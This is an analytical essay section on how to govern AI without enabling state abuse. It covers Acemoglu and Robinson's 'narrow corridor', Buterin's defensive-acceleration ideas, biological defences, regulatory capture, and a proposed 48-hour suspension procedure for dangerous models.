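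A society without a state isn't free either. According to MIT News, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that stateless societies prevent violence through restrictive customs, which they call the "cage of norms". A state can free people from these customs, but then organised citizens have to restrain the state. Liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where both state and society are strong. As one gains capacity, the other must keep up. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

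This suggests that each new power given to an AI agency should come with a new way for outsiders to examine its use. A legislature that lets inspectors enter data centres could at the same time pay for technical advisers to the courts and protect staff who report abuses. Bostrom wants to build the state's capacity before a crisis, and Acemoglu and Robinson's account suggests that building the public's capacity beforehand would be just as important.

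Catalyst's *Book Review* criticizes Acemoglu and Robinson for not defining "society" well enough, and argues that the corridor can't last because citizens would have to keep running forever to keep up with the state. The second objection is particularly serious for AI, because an agency can buy a better model within months, while judges, journalists and voters need years to learn what to ask about it. The theory also gives citizens no way to tell that they are falling behind.

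### Defensive and decentralised technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, would rather reduce the need for a powerful overseer. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't steer it the right way. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) develops this into a programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they harm and that don't put one group in charge. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easy, people either fight until the strongest rules or accept a permanent protector.

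Buterin responds to Bostrom's surveillance scheme by arguing that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He cites Covid-19, which may have come from government-funded virus research, though its origin is still disputed. He also cites the World Health Organization's undisputed slowness to accept that the virus spreads through the air. He expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety rule, though he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI disaster.

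Critics told Buterin that defences would take decades to build and that superintelligence might be only a few years away. He accepted much of this and proposed legal liability. If that was too weak, he proposed a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured user. But any one of the three bodies could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign, and could demand something in return for its signature.

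Dobler's *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Buterin considered a brake on AI hopeless and warned that AI safety could end in dominance by a few. Without a brake, defensive technology becomes more important. CryptoPotato's *Beyond DeFi* describes Buterin's related aim of "de-totalization", ensuring that whoever wins a struggle for power can't control everyone else.

### Whether biology offers a defence

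An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that number starts at 3, defenders must prevent more than two thirds of infections, which they can do by combining imperfect measures. If cleaner air prevents half of the infections and home isolation prevents 40 per cent of the rest, the number falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. For a virus as contagious as measles, which starts at about 15, the same measures would leave the number at 4.5, and the epidemic would keep growing until most people were immune.

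Vaccines have the best record. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. But trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and more than 1.5 million people had died by the time Western regulators authorised the first vaccines in December. Researchers have failed to make vaccines for some viruses, and still had no effective one for HIV four decades after identifying it. Vaccines also depend on the central authorities that Buterin distrusts. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines like Moderna's.

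Cleaner air works without anyone knowing which germ is in it, which would be a great advantage against a new one, but the evidence for it is thinner. During a measles epidemic in 1941, William Wells and colleagues found that about 13 per cent of susceptible pupils fell ill in Philadelphia classrooms with germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later school trials found less benefit, probably because children also infected each other elsewhere, such as on buses. A trial of air filters in Australian care homes, published in 2024, found fewer infections in the rooms with filters, but the difference could have been due to chance.

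Early detection has prevented harm at least once. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered extra vaccine doses to the city's children before anyone was paralysed. Sewage tests can cover a whole district without identifying anyone, so they are much less dangerous if misused than Bostrom's tags. But those scientists knew which virus to look for, and finding an unfamiliar one means reading all the genetic material in a sample and recognising a threat in it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* mentions a start-up, Radical Numerics, that says its AI model can identify engineered pathogens.

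Biology offers a partial defence, which works best against viruses that spread at a moderate rate and make people ill quickly. An attacker could choose a virus that does neither. Better defences would still reduce the number of attackers the police had to catch in advance, and so the amount of surveillance anyone could justify. They would not protect citizens from a government that used AI to dominate them.

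### How oversight favours incumbents

Even honest oversight can help large companies, because many of its costs are fixed. An audit that costs $5 million takes 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found such an effect in "Privacy and Market Concentration" (2023). Just after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. They mostly dropped small ones, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Legislators can exempt small developers, but careless ones may then go uninspected.

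Secrecy adds to the advantage. If the government classifies the standard for a dangerous model, a company with security-cleared staff and friends in the agency can find out roughly what it is, while a newcomer has to guess.

Staff who move between an agency and the companies it regulates bring expertise, but may also do favours for a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US financial regulator who left for private practice had generally been tougher before they left, perhaps to show off their skill. Winning cases can impress a law firm, but the companies that might hire a patent examiner want their applications granted. An AI agency's testers look more like the patent examiners, because their likely next employers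 are the companies they test.

Selective enforcement is the hardest abuse to prove, because each order may be lawful by itself. In 1972 President Nixon's White House gave the head of the tax service a list of hundreds of political opponents to investigate. He locked the list in a safe and did nothing, but an official who wanted to please the president could have found real errors in many of the opponents' tax returns.

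### Safeguards and what they cost

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) considers the objection that hostile officials would capture a power to veto military research and use it against inconvenient work. It replies that some risk of abuse is better than no restraint, and proposes a narrow scope and international observers. However, legislators have more options than accepting that risk or having no restraint, because each safeguard deals with a different abuse.

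| Safeguard | Abuse it mainly prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Divided powers, with one office investigating and another deciding | An official who invents a case against a target | Some hours, while the second office reads the file |
| Published reasons | Orders for purposes the law doesn't allow | None if publication follows the order |
| Appeal | Errors and grudges that outlast the emergency | None if the order stays in force meanwhile, weeks if it doesn't |
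| Several inspectors | One careless or captured laboratory settling the result | Little if they work at the same time |
| Expiry dates | Emergency orders that become permanent | None at first, but the agency must keep making its case |
| Access for legislators and courts | Secret favouritism, including refusals to act | Little in the emergency, much staff time later |

The number of inspectors who must agree matters as much as the total number. Suppose each of three laboratories has a 90 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe one dangerous. If all three must agree before a model is rejected, they reject a safe model only 0.1 per cent of the time but miss a dangerous one 27 per cent of the time. If two are enough, both error rates are 2.8 per cent. These figures assume that the laboratories err independently. If they share a method,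 a funder or a patron, they may no longer check one another, and three may be little better than one.

Expiry dates fail when renewal is routine. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than 40 times. Somebody other than the agency therefore needs to approve each extension. Court approval can become a formality too. From 1979 to 2012, the secret court that approves American intelligence surveillance refused 11 of almost 34,000 requests. Officials say the court made them amend many other requests, but it normally heard only the government's side.

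### An agency with 48 hours

Suppose a law lets an agency suspend an AI model or a class of experiments within 48 hours of a warning. An evaluator reports that a newly released model gives beginners workable plans for making a dangerous pathogen.

- **By hour 12**, investigators have given the company the evidence and sent the model to three laboratories. The agency, the legislature and the courts have each appointed one of them.
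- **By hour 36**, the laboratories have repeated the test on the model and on its closest rivals. The company may offer a narrower remedy, such as blocking questions about biology.
- **By hour 48**, a separate official decides. The official may suspend the model only if two laboratories put it above a published threshold, severe harm could occur before ordinary procedures finish, and no narrower remedy would work. Any rival model that fails gets the same treatment, whereas the June 2026 export directive covered only one company's models.
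- **On day 3**, the agency publishes its reasons without the details that would help an attacker. A judge and a legislative committee receive everything.
- **On day 7**, the judge hears the agency, the company and an independent advocate for the model's users. The agency has to prove its case.
- **On day 14**, the order lapses unless the judge extends it, once, for up to 30 days. After that, the agency needs an ordinary rule that binds every developer.

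The judge should ask whether the evidence met the published test at the time and whether the agency applied that test to everyone, as well as whether the danger was real. If a suspension costs $200 million and has a 1 per cent chance of preventing $100 billion of damage, its expected benefit is $1 billion and the agency should order it. Yet 99 of every 100 such orders will have prevented nothing. Even an honest agency will therefore have a long record of false alarms, which a dishonest agency could use to hide abuses.

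Experiments need different terms, because stopping one suddenly can ruin months of work or leave dangerous material unattended. Researchers should have time to store that material safely, and projects that are urgent for patients should have a quick route to an exemption. A pause can also easily cover too many experiments. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, which stopped 21 projects, and officials later exempted about half of them. The pause lasted until December 2017. The rules above would have required a permanent replacement within six weeks.

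An official could abuse an order within the first two weeks by timing it to spoil a rival's share sale or silence a popular chatbot just before an election, and the judge's ruling would come too late. The law could forbid a second order on the same evidence and require compensation for orders issued without a reasonable basis, paid from general taxes so that the agency doesn't hesitate in a real emergency. It should also require a judge's consent before the agency suspends most of the country's leading models at once, because someone planning an AI-enabled coup would want to switch off every model but their own.

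The agency could also protect a company it favored by doing nothing, which would leave a judge no order to review. Evaluators and competitors would therefore need the right to ask the court to order a test that the agency had refused. An auditor who reports to the legislature could examine the warnings the agency did not act on and publish how many concerned each company.
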